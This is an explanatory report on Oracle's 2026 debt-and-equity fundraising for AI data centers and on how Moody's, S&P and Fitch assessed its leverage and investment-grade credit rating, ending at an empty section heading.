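# Oracle's investment-grade credit rating and its $50 billion raise of February 2026

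## Credit ratings and what Oracle set out to raise in February 2026

Oracle is an American software company, long known for its databases, that now also runs data centers full of AI chips and sells their computing power to firms such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On February 1, 2026, Oracle announced that it would raise $45 to $50 billion during the year to build more of this capacity, about half by borrowing and half by selling shares. It also said it would keep its investment-grade credit rating. Oracle does not fully control that rating, because three private agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, set it.

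### What a rating claims

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, expressed as a letter grade, of a borrower's ability to pay its debts. The *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes it as an estimate of relative credit risk, meaning that an agency ranks borrowers against one another. For example, S&P Global Ratings (2024) considers a bond rated AA less likely to default than one rated BBB, though the AA bond may still default. According to Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024), a grade does not imply a particular probability of default, is not a view on a bond's market price or how easily its holder could sell it, and is not a recommendation. Two companies with the same grade may also differ slightly in risk.

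Credit ratings are based partly on forecasts, which matters a great deal for Oracle because most of its promised revenue is years away. An agency can leave a rating unchanged while a company's current figures get worse, if it believes they will recover. The reliability of the rating then depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Fitch's forecasts can draw on unpublished projections from a company's managers, and Fitch points out that nobody can verify a prediction as a fact. Fitch also does not audit the borrower. It relies on information from the company, its bankers and other sources that it finds credible, investigates within reason, and does not guarantee that the information is accurate or complete.

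S&P and Fitch use the same letters for long-term debt. Moody's has its own, which correspond step by step. The part of the scale that concerns Oracle, as the California State Treasurer's *What Credit Ratings Mean* lines it up, is this:

| Moody's | S&P | Fitch | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | A- | A- | Investment grade |
| Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | Investment grade |
| Baa2 | BBB | BBB | Investment grade |
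| Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- | Investment grade (lowest) |
| Ba1 | BB+ | BB+ | Junk (highest) |

Each row is one notch. Ratings of Baa3 or BBB- and above are investment grade, and those below are speculative grade, commonly called junk. The drop from BBB- to BB+ is only one notch, but it can cost a borrower far more than other one-notch drops because many investment funds and bond indexes base their rules on that boundary. Even the BBB grades carry some risk under the agencies' definitions, which Morgan Stanley's *Credit Ratings* collects. Moody's says Baa debt may have "certain speculative characteristics", while S&P and Fitch both consider the borrower's capacity to pay adequate but more vulnerable to worsening business or economic conditions.

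A credit rating comes with an outlook, which the glossary in *Richard Hunter explains ... Ratings* defines as the likely direction of the rating over one to two years. The outlook can be positive, stable or negative. If Moody's rates a company Baa2 with a negative outlook, the company is two notches above junk and its next rating change is more likely to be a downgrade than an upgrade. A rating watch is a stronger signal, used when a change has become more probable.

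### The measures behind the argument

Much of the dispute about Oracle turns on a few figures, which different people calculate differently.

EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. It approximates what a business earns from its operations before those deductions. Depreciation and amortization account for the gradual wearing out of its assets. In the six months to November 30, 2025, Oracle had operating income of $9.0 billion after deducting $3.1 billion of depreciation and $0.8 billion of amortization, so its EBITDA was about $12.9 billion.

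Leverage is debt divided by a year's EBITDA. In *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, a Reuters article of August 2026, Ranganathan put Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion at roughly 4.3 times EBITDA (4.3x), when Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all below 1x. But the figure depends on how debt and earnings are measured. For November 2025, dividing Oracle's borrowings by twice the half-year EBITDA above gives about 4.2x, whereas CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* gave 2.8x for the same date. CreditSights used net leverage, which subtracts a company's cash from its debt. That explains only part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from a more generous measure of earnings, for instance one that adds back stock-based pay. A leverage figure from one agency should therefore not be compared with a limit set by another.

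EBITDA also leaves out capital spending, which is where most of Oracle's money goes. Free cash flow accounts for it by subtracting what a company spends on equipment and other lasting assets from the cash its operations bring in. In the quarter to November 30, 2025, Oracle's operations brought in $2.1 billion and its capital spending was $12 billion, so its free cash flow was about minus $10 billion.

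The last two measures come from the market, not the accounts. A spread is the extra yield that a bond pays over US Treasury debt of similar maturity, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If a ten-year Treasury bond yields 4% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.5%, the spread is 150 basis points. A credit default swap is a contract that insures against a borrower's default, and its price rises as traders grow more worried. Ranganathan reported a price of 215 basis points a year for five-year contracts on Oracle, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $215,000 a year, compared with around $80,000 for its peers.

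### Why Oracle needed the money

Oracle had sold far more computing power than it had built. Its remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it had yet to deliver, stood at $523.3 billion on November 30, 2025, against $97.3 billion a year before. Oracle (2025) reported that $68 billion of this was added in the latest quarter, with new commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others. Rahul Bhojwani, Fitch's lead analyst on Oracle, wrote in a comment included in The DESK's *Investor Demand* that multi-year contracts "obligate Oracle to provide AI compute capacity to customers". Oracle has to have that capacity before it can charge for it.

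Oracle expected to recognize about 10% of the $523.3 billion as revenue within twelve months, 30% over the two years after that, 35% over the following two, and the remaining quarter later. It has to spend before most of that revenue arrives, though its managers argued that outsiders exaggerated how early. In the *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, on December 10, 2025, Doug Kehring, the principal financial officer, explained that the company leases its land, buildings and power and pays nothing on a lease until the landlord hands over a finished data center. Nearly all of the capital spending goes on the equipment inside, which Oracle buys late. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said that only a couple of months pass between the first expenses at a site and the first revenue.

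That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Oracle pays for idle buildings, but it is less helpful on the question of cash. When Oracle buys the chips itself, it pays the whole price at the start and recovers the money from the customer's payments over the years of the contract. Magouyrk acknowledged that this way of equipping a data center requires the most cash, and named two alternatives: customers can bring their own chips, or suppliers can rent chips to Oracle. Both would reduce the amount Oracle had to borrow.

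Oracle's last accounts before the February announcement were in its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed in December. Oracle owed $108.1 billion, of which $8.1 billion was due within a year. Its debt had risen from $92.6 billion six months earlier, mainly because of an $18 billion bond sale in September. It held $19.8 billion in cash and securities, including a one-time $4.3 billion from the sale of its stake in the chip designer Ampere. Over the previous twelve months, its operations had brought in $22.3 billion, a tenth more than in the year before, but capital spending had more than tripled, from $10.7 billion to $35.5 billion. Free cash flow had therefore fallen from $9.5 billion to minus $13.2 billion. The outflow had sped up by the latest quarter, and at that quarter's pace the cash in hand would have lasted about six months. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent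 is Next AI 'Bombshell'*, pointed out that Oracle had also committed itself to $248 billion of future data-center rent, which it did not yet have to put on its balance sheet and which none of these figures includes.

Oracle's shares had their worst fall in almost 11 months after the company's December results showed quarterly capital spending of about $12 billion, when analysts had expected $8.25 billion (Fortune, 2025). Kehring had also raised the spending forecast for the full fiscal year by about $15 billion. On the call, Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked how much Oracle would need to raise. Magouyrk replied that some analysts expected upwards of $100 billion and that Oracle would need less, "if not substantially less", but he gave no figure. *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026) quoted Bank of America researchers who considered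 uncertainty about how much the big cloud companies would borrow the main risk to the bond market that year. By the end of January, Oracle's bonds had been trading like junk for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026), although all three agencies still rated the company two notches above junk.

### The plan of February 1

On a Sunday in February 2026, Oracle announced that it expected to raise $45 to $50 billion, before fees, during the calendar year to build capacity its largest cloud customers had already contracted for (Oracle, 2026). It named AMD, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, TikTok and xAI among those customers.

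Oracle planned to raise about half of the money through "a single, one-time issuance" of senior unsecured bonds early in the year. These bonds have no collateral, so buyers rely on the company's general ability to pay. Oracle said it did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026. The other half would come from shares. A modest part of that would be mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and must convert to common stock on a set date. Up to $20 billion would come from an at-the-market program, in which a company gradually sells new common shares at the going price. Goldman Sachs was to lead the bond sale and Citigroup the share sales. Oracle priced $25 billion of bonds the next day and sold $5 billion of the preferred stock that week. Together with the full at-the-market program, these sales would raise $50 billion.

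Oracle said that the mix of debt and equity would "maintain a solid investment-grade balance sheet" and that the plan reflected its commitment to an investment-grade rating. Kehring and Magouyrk had both said much the same in December. Oracle did not commit to keeping the rating it had, so all three agencies could downgrade it by one notch without Oracle breaking its commitment.

The statement about bonds was also an expectation, and Oracle attached the usual warnings. It said its plans might change for reasons including a customer's inability to fund its commitments, delays in building data centers, and new business that made it reconsider how much capital it needed. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* questioned whether $50 billion would be enough. The forecasts in IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026), an article in a capital markets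 trade magazine, supported that doubt. They had Oracle burning through $23.6 billion in fiscal 2026, $21.4 billion in fiscal 2027 and $17.9 billion in fiscal 2028, a total of about $63 billion before repaying any old debt. In November Oracle sought another $10 billion in bonds and $10 billion in shares.

### The ratings in February and in December

In February, Moody's kept Oracle's rating at Baa2 and S&P kept it at BBB, both with negative outlooks, while Fitch kept it at BBB with a stable outlook, IFR reported. S&P lowered its rating to BBB- with a stable outlook on July 9, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry.

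The other two agencies last acted on November 2, when they rated the new bonds. Fitch affirmed Oracle's BBB rating and stable outlook, as the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026), and also rated the new bonds BBB. Moody's affirmed its Baa2 rating and kept its outlook negative, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

| Agency | February 2026 | December 2026 | Notches above junk in December |
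|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Baa2, negative | Baa2, negative | 2 |
| S&P | BBB, negative | BBB-, stable | 1 |
| Fitch | BBB, stable | BBB, stable | 2 |

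## Oracle's case that selling shares protects the rating

Oracle pays for chips before customers pay to use them. If it borrows the whole price, its debt rises at once but its EBITDA doesn't, so its leverage, the ratio of debt to EBITDA, climbs until the revenue arrives. Oracle never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares, so that money adds nothing to its debt. When half the money comes from shares, leverage still climbs, but to a lower peak. The peak matters for the rating because each agency has a downgrade trigger, a level that would lead it to lower the rating if leverage stayed above it.

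The argument works only if earnings catch up, and there are signs that they have begun to. For the quarter from June to August 2026, Oracle (2026) reported operating income of $6.7 billion, 57% more than a year earlier. Revenue from cloud infrastructure, the business that rents out computing power, more than doubled to $7.4 billion. At its investor day in October, Oracle (2026) set a target of at least $225 billion in total revenue for fiscal 2030, more than three times its fiscal 2026 revenue. If Oracle comes close to that target, the period of high leverage will be short, and the company mainly needs to get through it. Its rivals carry far less debt relative to their earnings, and Oracle was the first of the big cloud companies to raise the money in the public stock market, IFR noted.

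### The mandatory convertible preferred stock

In the first week of February, Oracle sold $5 billion of preferred stock, which is partly like a bond and partly like a share. The stock pays a dividend of 6.5% a year, or $325 million, but Oracle does not repay the $5 billion. Securities of this kind usually convert into common stock about three years after the sale, whether or not the holders want them to.

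How many common shares they get depends on the price at that time. According to IFR, the banks set the terms from Oracle's closing price of $160.06 on Monday, February 2, with a conversion premium of 25%, which puts the upper threshold at about $200. In the usual design, holders receive the largest number of shares if the price ends up at or below the lower figure, and the smallest number if it ends up at or above the higher one. In between, they receive just enough shares to be worth what they paid. For the whole $5 billion, that works out as follows:

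| Oracle's share price at conversion | New common shares | Value to holders |
|---|---|---|
| $116 | 31.2 million | $3.6 billion |
| $160 | 31.2 million | $5.0 billion |
| $180 | 27.8 million | $5.0 billion |
| $200 | 25.0 million | $5.0 billion |
| $240 | 25.0 million | $6.0 billion |

Holders receive a dividend in exchange for bearing the whole loss if the stock falls and missing the first 25% of any rise. Oracle's shares ended that same week at $136.48, 14.7% below the price used to set the terms. The arrangement appeals to Oracle because it knew from the first day the most shares it would have to issue, about 1% of the total.

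Bankers on the deal told IFR that Oracle could have sold more of this stock. The dividend came in toward the low end of the 6.25% to 7.25% range they had marketed, and Oracle left out the customary option to enlarge the deal by 15%. It chose to rely on ordinary shares for the rest.

Rating agencies decide how much of a security like this to treat as equity, from none to all of it. The portion treated as equity is called equity credit. The case for full credit is much stronger for stock that must soon convert to common shares than for stock that the company must one day redeem for cash. The choice makes little difference for Oracle. With yearly EBITDA of about $30 billion, counting all $5 billion as debt would add less than 0.2x to leverage, and counting half would add less than 0.1x. The preferred stock may have mattered more as a signal. PPC Land reported that S&P cited it in July as evidence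 that Oracle was firmly committed to an investment-grade rating, but S&P still lowered the rating.

### The at-the-market program

The other $20 billion was to come from common shares, which count as equity under any agency's method. In an at-the-market program, a company registers the shares with the SEC and appoints banks as its agents, telling them how much to sell and usually setting a minimum price. The banks then sell new shares on the stock exchange during normal trading, and the company receives the market price minus a commission. The company can change the pace or stop at any time. Oracle said in February that it would sell "flexibly over time", depending on market conditions and its need for money.

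A company that sells a large block of stock at once normally has to offer a discount. Selling gradually avoids most of that discount, but the company does not know in advance what price it will get or how many shares it will have to issue. If the price halves, raising $20 billion takes twice as many shares.

Oracle could have started selling the other $20 billion of shares as soon as the preferred stock settled on February 5. In its March results, Oracle (2026) said that it had not yet begun. It sold the full $20 billion in the quarter from June to August, at an average of roughly $1.5 billion a week. For the first four months of the plan, Oracle had therefore raised only $5 billion, through preferred stock, of the equity meant to balance $25 billion of new bonds.

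### Leverage if Oracle had borrowed it all

Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion, at about 4.3 times EBITDA, implies EBITDA of roughly $30 billion. That fits the end of May 2026. Operating income for fiscal 2026 was $20.6 billion, according to Oracle (2026), which leaves about $9.5 billion for depreciation and amortization. Had Oracle borrowed the $25 billion that it planned to raise from shares, its debt would have been $154.5 billion and its leverage about 5.1x. The same arithmetic can take in the $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares that Oracle sold in November:

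| Case, with EBITDA held at $30.1 billion | Debt | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reported debt | $129.5 billion | 4.3x |
| The $25 billion of planned equity borrowed instead | $154.5 billion | 5.1x |
| Reported debt plus November's bonds | $139.5 billion | 4.6x |
| November included, with all $35 billion of equity borrowed instead | $174.5 billion | 5.8x |

A difference of 0.8x, or 1.2x after November, is large for a company this close to a downgrade. In the August Reuters analysis, Andrew Chang of S&P, which had just cut Oracle's rating, expected the company's leverage on S&P's measure to peak at 4.4x. He said S&P could downgrade it again if leverage stayed above 4.5x. Another $25 billion of debt would use up more than that 0.1x of room unless Oracle's yearly EBITDA exceeded $250 billion, which is more than its revenue target for 2030. On S&P's forecast, Oracle would therefore have been heading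 for junk without the equity. This is the best evidence for Oracle's case.

Comparing leverage alone slightly understates Oracle's case because it leaves out interest. At the 7% or more that Oracle paid in November, another $25 billion of bonds would have cost at least $1.75 billion a year in interest. Dividends on the preferred stock and the $20 billion of common shares come to around $0.6 billion a year at Oracle's current common dividend of $2 a share, which the company can cut without defaulting.

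The comparison is also weakened by holding EBITDA constant, while the whole plan assumes growth. If EBITDA rose by 19%, leverage on $154.5 billion of debt would be back to 4.3x, and Oracle's operating income has recently been growing much faster than that. Selling shares therefore protects the rating for a limited time. If earnings grow quickly, shareholders will have given up part of the company to avoid a problem that would soon have gone away. But $25 billion may not be enough if earnings grow slowly. The sale is most valuable between these two cases, when the growth is delayed but still comes.

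The 5.1x in the table also isn't comparable with S&P's limit of 4.5x, because S&P's own figure for May was 3.6x, not the table's 4.3x. The argument from Chang's forecast avoids this problem because it uses S&P's measure throughout. Selling shares also doesn't reduce what others borrow by relying on Oracle's promises to pay rent. The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026) mentioned $38 billion of loans for data centers that the developer Vantage is to build in Wisconsin and Texas, with Oracle as the intended tenant.

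Finally, the comparison assumes that Oracle would have built just as much with borrowed money, which may not be true. Capital spending in fiscal 2026 was about $55.7 billion, above the $50 billion target, and Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, told analysts in June to expect $70 billion in fiscal 2027, plus $20 to $25 billion that customers would repay, according to the Indian magazine Outlook Business. If selling shares made it easier to approve some of that spending, part of the equity paid for more data centers instead of replacing debt.

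### How bond analysts and investors responded

Bond investors and analysts mostly liked the plan, as one would expect, since equity absorbs losses before bonds do. Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger, analysts at Morgan Stanley, had expected Oracle to wait to sell equity until it was at greater risk of becoming a fallen angel, a company whose bonds drop from investment grade to junk. The DESK quoted them as saying that Oracle was "being more proactive earlier on than we thought it would be". They expected the bonds to do well at first but stayed cautious about the longer term because the plan covered one step of a multi-year build-out.

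Tom Murphy, head of investment-grade credit at the fund manager Columbia Threadneedle, had a similar reservation. He told IFR that the fundraising was a positive step and gave Oracle "a runway for the year", after which investors would have to work out what the company needed next. IFR also reported that the preferred stock and the share program helped Oracle get better terms on its $25 billion of bonds.

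The most detailed support came in April, when *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) raised CreditSights' recommendation on Oracle from "market perform" to "outperform". Like Oracle, Chalfin and Pugh argued that EBITDA would grow faster than debt. They expected leverage, with leases counted as debt, to fall from about 4.2x at the end of fiscal 2026 to 3.8x a year later and 3.6x the year after that. They expected this decline even after raising their forecasts of capital spending to $67.5 billion for fiscal 2027 and $85 billion for fiscal 2028.

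However, their upgrade supports Oracle's case less than it seems to. It was advice to buy the bonds, based partly on attractive spreads, and a bond can be a good purchase at the right price even if its issuer is likely to be downgraded. They also kept their warning about OpenAI, treating its ability to pay as a binary risk. No mix of debt and equity in the range Oracle considered would make up for the loss of its largest contracts.

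Chalfin and Pugh thought Oracle's statements about borrowing left room for more. They expected Oracle to add $10 billion of net debt in each of fiscal 2027 and 2028, and to sell perhaps $15 to $20 billion of bonds a year in total, including those that refinanced old debt.

### What Oracle said about more bonds, and what it sold

In February and again in March, Oracle said that it did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026. In June, it said that it did not expect to issue additional debt in the calendar year, which would also cover loans. On November 2, it sold $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of common stock.

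New business does not explain Oracle's need for cash in November very well, although Oracle had warned in February that it might change its plans. Oracle said in March that most of its new contracts would need no extra fundraising, since customers were paying for the chips in advance or supplying their own. In September, it confirmed that another $30 billion of contracts had no effect on its plans to raise capital. If the new business needed no extra fundraising, the need for cash in November must have come mainly from older contracts, or from a decision to collect the money sooner.

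The second explanation has some merit. In June, Oracle told investors it planned to raise about $40 billion from debt and equity in fiscal 2027, including the $20 billion share program. That program and the $20 billion borrowed in November add up to $40 billion, so Oracle did not raise more than planned. It borrowed at least two months early, since any debt in the June plan would have had to wait until January 2027. By the end of the fiscal year, leverage should be the same as it would have been under that plan.

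The overshoot is much larger when measured against the February plan. Oracle had expected to raise $45 to $50 billion in calendar 2026, and it raised $70 billion. It kept to the planned proportions, with $35 billion of bonds and $35 billion of equity, but most of the equity came late. In fiscal 2026, which ended in May, Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and only $5 billion of equity, so about nine-tenths of the money was borrowed. So far in fiscal 2027, it has raised $30 billion of equity and $10 billion of debt.

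### What it cost shareholders

When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a claim on a smaller fraction of its profits, which is called dilution. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) counted 2.88 billion common shares on June 12. The November sale added 86.2 million, or 3%. Oracle reported the total raised by its at-the-market program but not the average price. Raising $20 billion would have taken 125 million shares at $160 or 167 million at $120. With the 31 million for the preferred stock, the total is between 240 and 285 million new shares. Someone who owned 1% of Oracle in June and bought no more shares would end up with about 0.91% or 0.92%.

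Profits have grown faster than the share count so far. In the quarter to August, net income available to common shareholders rose by 60% and earnings per share by 55%, which implies that Oracle had about 3% more shares on average than a year earlier. The average understates the full increase, because Oracle was still selling shares during the quarter. Even so, in September the company raised its forecast of adjusted earnings per share for the fiscal year from $8.05 to $8.10.

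Oracle's most expensive share sale came in November, when it priced stock at $116 a share, 11.2% below the last close before the filing, $130.67, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). At that close, Oracle could have raised the same $10 billion with 9.7 million fewer shares. The discount gave the buyers about $1.3 billion at the expense of existing shareholders. Some of it was probably unavoidable, since the news itself pushed the price down. The shares slipped 3.5% before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026).

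The speed of the sale also surprised people. On October 28, Oracle had pledged to raise no more than $20 billion of new money through fiscal 2030. Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, wrote that the sale raised fresh questions about how urgently the company needed cash. The pledge had sent the shares up by as much as 12.8%, to $148.48, according to Now Finance's *甲骨文料2030年營收達2250億美元 股價飆逾12%*, but they had lost the whole gain by the Friday before the sale. Oracle sold $10 billion of stock at 22% below the previous week's high, which suggests that it either needed the money soon or expected the price to fall further.

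Shareholders might also ask why Oracle kept paying a dividend. At 50 cents a share each quarter, it costs about $5.8 billion a year, so two years of dividends exceed what Oracle raised by selling stock in November. Suspending the dividend would have protected the rating without issuing new shares or selling them at a discount. But it would also have alarmed investors who hold the stock for income, which Oracle had good reason to avoid while trying to sell them $30 billion of shares.

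### Whether the missed expectations weaken the case

Each dollar Oracle raises from shareholders is a dollar it does not have to borrow, whether or not its forecasts are reliable. November's sale brought in as much from shares as from bonds. The sale also fits the path that CreditSights laid out in April, which allowed for $10 billion of net new debt in fiscal 2027. Oracle's willingness to sell shares at $116 is some evidence that it means what it says about the rating, because it accepted a real cost to avoid borrowing the full $20 billion.

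But the claim that leverage will peak at a tolerable level also depends on how much Oracle borrows in total, which investors can judge only from Oracle's statements and their own estimates. Oracle's statements about its borrowing proved wrong in 2026. On November 20, Oracle called the latest sale its "final capital raise" and said it expected to fund its own growth from fiscal 2029. That statement doesn't rule out vendor financing, which Oracle is also counting on. Vendor financing lets Oracle pay suppliers for equipment over time, and the money it owes them can weigh on its credit much as a bond does. The October limit also excludes the refinancing of old debt. A careful bond investor would add some further borrowing to any forecast built on Oracle's statements, as Chalfin and Pugh did in April.

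If Oracle runs short of money again, selling shares will be a worse remedy than it was in February, because the likely causes, such as a late data center or a customer who cannot pay, would also push down its share price. At $160 a share, raising $10 billion means selling about 2% of the company. At $116 it means selling 3%, and at $80 it would mean selling more than 4%. This is a good reason to sell shares early, before lenders get worried, and the Morgan Stanley analysts gave Oracle credit for doing so. But Oracle sold only $5 billion of its equity on terms set at the February price.

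## How Moody's and Fitch judged Oracle's leverage

Moody's and Fitch both expected Oracle's debt to grow faster than its earnings for a while, and neither has cut its rating. But Moody's has had a negative outlook on Oracle since July 2025, while Fitch has kept its outlook stable.

### Temporary and sustained leverage

Suppose two companies each have $100 billion of debt and $25 billion of yearly EBITDA, for leverage of 4x. The first has signed contracts that should raise its EBITDA to $40 billion within two years, which would lower its leverage to 2.5x without repaying any debt. The second expects no growth. Both would exceed an agency's limit of 3.5x today, but only the second would be likely to stay above it.

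An agency that downgraded the first company would probably have to upgrade it again two years later. Ratings that changed that often would be of little use to someone holding a 30-year bond. Agencies therefore tend to apply their limits to leverage that lasts. A company can exceed a limit and keep a stable outlook if the agency expects its leverage to come back down within a period the agency judges short enough.

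The decision therefore relies on the forecast being accurate. Oracle's leverage in 2028 depends on whether data centers open on time, how much they earn, whether customers pay, and how much more Oracle borrows before then.

### Moody's: the same rating with a warning attached

On July 28, 2025, Moody's affirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating but changed the outlook from stable to negative. Oracle then owed about $93 billion. The Investing.com article *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025) reported that Oracle's leverage was already above 4x at the end of May on Moody's adjusted measure. When Moody's calculates a company's debt, it generally includes obligations such as leases that have already begun, so its figures tend to be higher than those in the company's accounts.

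Moody's also subtracts dividends from free cash flow, which many companies don't. It put Oracle's figure for fiscal 2025 at minus $5.1 billion, of which $4.7 billion was dividends, so the business had roughly broken even before paying them. For fiscal 2026 Moody's expected minus $6 billion "or worse". Oracle's outflow in the single quarter to November 2025 was about $10 billion before any dividend, already more than the $6 billion in Moody's forecast for the full year.

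Moody's left the rating alone mainly because Oracle had a large, profitable software business with customers around the world and had said it would commit to equipment and leases only once it had orders to support them. One recent contract was to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. Still, Moody's thought the speed of the change and the possible scale of the investment were risks to the rating, particularly in an industry that was still changing.

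Oracle then signed $300 billion of AI contracts, mostly with OpenAI. According to *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts*, Moody's saw "tremendous potential" in them but also a greater risk from depending on a few large AI customers. It projected leverage of 4x and a long period of negative free cash flow, and took no action on the rating.

By February 2026 Moody's forecast was considerably worse. It wrote that Oracle's leverage "could approach 5x temporarily" and that no other big cloud company was as indebted, or losing as much cash, at the start of its building program. Ranganathan quoted both remarks in August, after S&P had cut its rating, but they date from February. Moody's affirmed its own rating that month, partly because equity made up a meaningful share of Oracle's funding.

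Oracle had already announced its plan to sell $25 billion of equity when Moody's made its estimate, so Moody's thought leverage could come close to 5x even with that money.

Leasing data centers didn't fully reassure Moody's either. Its analyst David Gonzales told Reuters that leases lower a company's upfront costs but limit its options later. Oracle can't sell a leased data center or borrow against it.

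Moody's affirmed the rating again on November 2 and gave Oracle's new bonds the same Baa2. Leverage was still above 4x, Eastmoney reported, and free cash flow over the twelve months to August 31 was minus $35 billion, about seven times the outflow in fiscal 2025. Moody's thought the whole AI building program, including chips and leased sites, might cost more than $500 billion. It kept the outlook negative because of the size of the spending, uncertainty about how Oracle would fund it, and Oracle's reliance on OpenAI.

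Oracle's leverage on Moody's measure was "above 4x" in both May 2025 and August 2026, which could mean 4.1x or 4.9x. Even so, Moody's has evidently been willing to keep a Baa2 rating at that level for a company it expects to recover. Its three reasons all concern things that could prevent leverage from falling later, rather than current leverage. This suggests that Moody's would be more likely to downgrade Oracle because it lost confidence in the recovery than because debt to EBITDA reached a particular level.

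Moody's may not wait much longer to decide on Oracle's rating. An outlook normally covers one to two years, and the current one will be two years old in July 2027. Moody's does not have to decide by then, but a warning becomes less informative to investors the longer it stays in place.

### Fitch: a lower limit and a different measure

Fitch said in February that it would consider negative action if Oracle's leverage stayed above 3.5x, or above 4x with rents included. Fitch's measure gives lower figures than Moody's, so the 3.5x limit is less strict than it looks beside Moody's forecast of nearly 5x. Moody's already put Oracle's leverage above 4x in May 2025. In October 2025, after Oracle had sold another $18 billion of bonds, Fitch expected leverage only to approach 3.5x during fiscal 2026. Part of the gap is probably due to Fitch's general practice of adding stock-based pay, which uses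 no cash, back to EBITDA.

Oracle rents much of what it uses, so the leverage compared with the 4x limit includes its leases. EBITDA is calculated after subtracting ordinary rent, so the calculation adds that rent back to earnings and counts the leases as debt, commonly at eight times a year's rent. For example, a company with $105 billion of debt, $30 billion of EBITDA and $2 billion of yearly rent has leverage of 3.5x without rents and about 3.8x with them. If its rent were $5 billion, leverage including rents would be about 4.1x, and the company would exceed the limit without having borrowed anything more.

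In the October 2025 forecast, leverage fell "meaningfully" in fiscal 2028 as revenue from AI computing arrived. Fitch considered the risk manageable because Oracle's spending was tied to multiyear contracts with financially strong customers, and it expected Oracle to recover the whole investment within the usual term of those contracts. By February, Fitch expected leverage to exceed 3.5x temporarily but kept the outlook stable.

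Much of the October forecast was soon out of date. The table compares the assumptions in *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025) with later figures, including Fitch's November 2, 2026 forecasts, as Eastmoney reported them.

| | Fitch in October 2025 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Peak of over $40 billion in fiscal 2027 | $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026; about $70 billion planned for fiscal 2027, after customer repayments |
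| Free cash flow before dividends | Worse than minus $11 billion in fiscal 2026 and 2027 | Negative in the near term, clearly positive in fiscal 2029 (Fitch) |
| Revenue | Near $100 billion by fiscal 2028 | Over $180 billion in 2029 (Fitch) |
| Contracted future revenue | $455 billion | $664 billion |
| Cash and securities | About $11 billion | Over $37 billion |

Oracle's capital spending passed the peak Fitch had forecast, a year early and by a wide margin. The recovery in cash flow also seems to be delayed by about a year. But Oracle has $209 billion more in contracts than when Fitch made that forecast, and Fitch now expects far more revenue from the additional spending. Fitch underestimated the size of the whole program, including the revenue that is supposed to pay for it.

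### Whether leverage can fall as fast as Fitch expects

Oracle's reported debt comes to $139.5 billion with November's bonds. For that to be 3.5 times EBITDA, Oracle would need EBITDA of $39.9 billion, about a third more than the $30.1 billion it earned in fiscal 2026. By the summer, it had already closed most of that gap. Operating income in the quarter to August was $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion at a yearly rate. Adding fiscal 2026's $9.5 billion of depreciation and amortization, which has surely grown since, gives at least $36.3 billion. These figures come from Oracle's accounts, and Fitch's own measure would probably be more favorable.

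A breach of the limit could therefore be short if Oracle stopped borrowing, but the risk is that its debt keeps growing along with its earnings. Analysts estimated in February that Oracle's debt could reach almost $300 billion by the end of the decade, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026). Oracle has since pledged to raise far less than it would need to reach that level, but its earlier statements about borrowing were not very reliable.

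The next table compares Fitch's 2029 revenue forecast with three levels of debt. The 55% margin is at the lower end of what Fitch expected in October 2025. The 40% margin and $120 billion revenue are only examples of a disappointing result.

| Revenue | EBITDA margin | EBITDA | Leverage with $140 billion of debt | With $200 billion | With $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 billion | 55% | $99 billion | 1.4x | 2.0x | 3.0x |
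| $180 billion | 40% | $72 billion | 1.9x | 2.8x | 4.2x |
| $120 billion | 55% | $66 billion | 2.1x | 3.0x | 4.5x |
| $120 billion | 40% | $48 billion | 2.9x | 4.2x | 6.3x |

Fitch's position is stronger than the missed forecasts might suggest. With debt near today's level, leverage ends up below 3.5x even if Oracle misses the revenue forecast by a third and earns a much lower margin. If Fitch is right about revenue and margins, Oracle could double its debt and stay within the limit.

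However, the columns and rows are not independent, because if data centers open late or a large customer can't pay, Oracle will have less revenue and need to borrow more, which moves it down and to the right at once. Rent makes the bottom row even worse. Oracle had signed roughly $260 billion of data-center leases by June, and S&P's Chang said that such leases run for 15 to 19 years, so the rent might average about $15 billion a year. Even with only $140 billion of debt, adding eight times that annual rent brings leverage to 4.1x, which is above Fitch's second limit. Critics who count future commitments get much higher figures. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts Oracle's real leverage at 9.3x.

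### Whether Oracle has enough cash to get there

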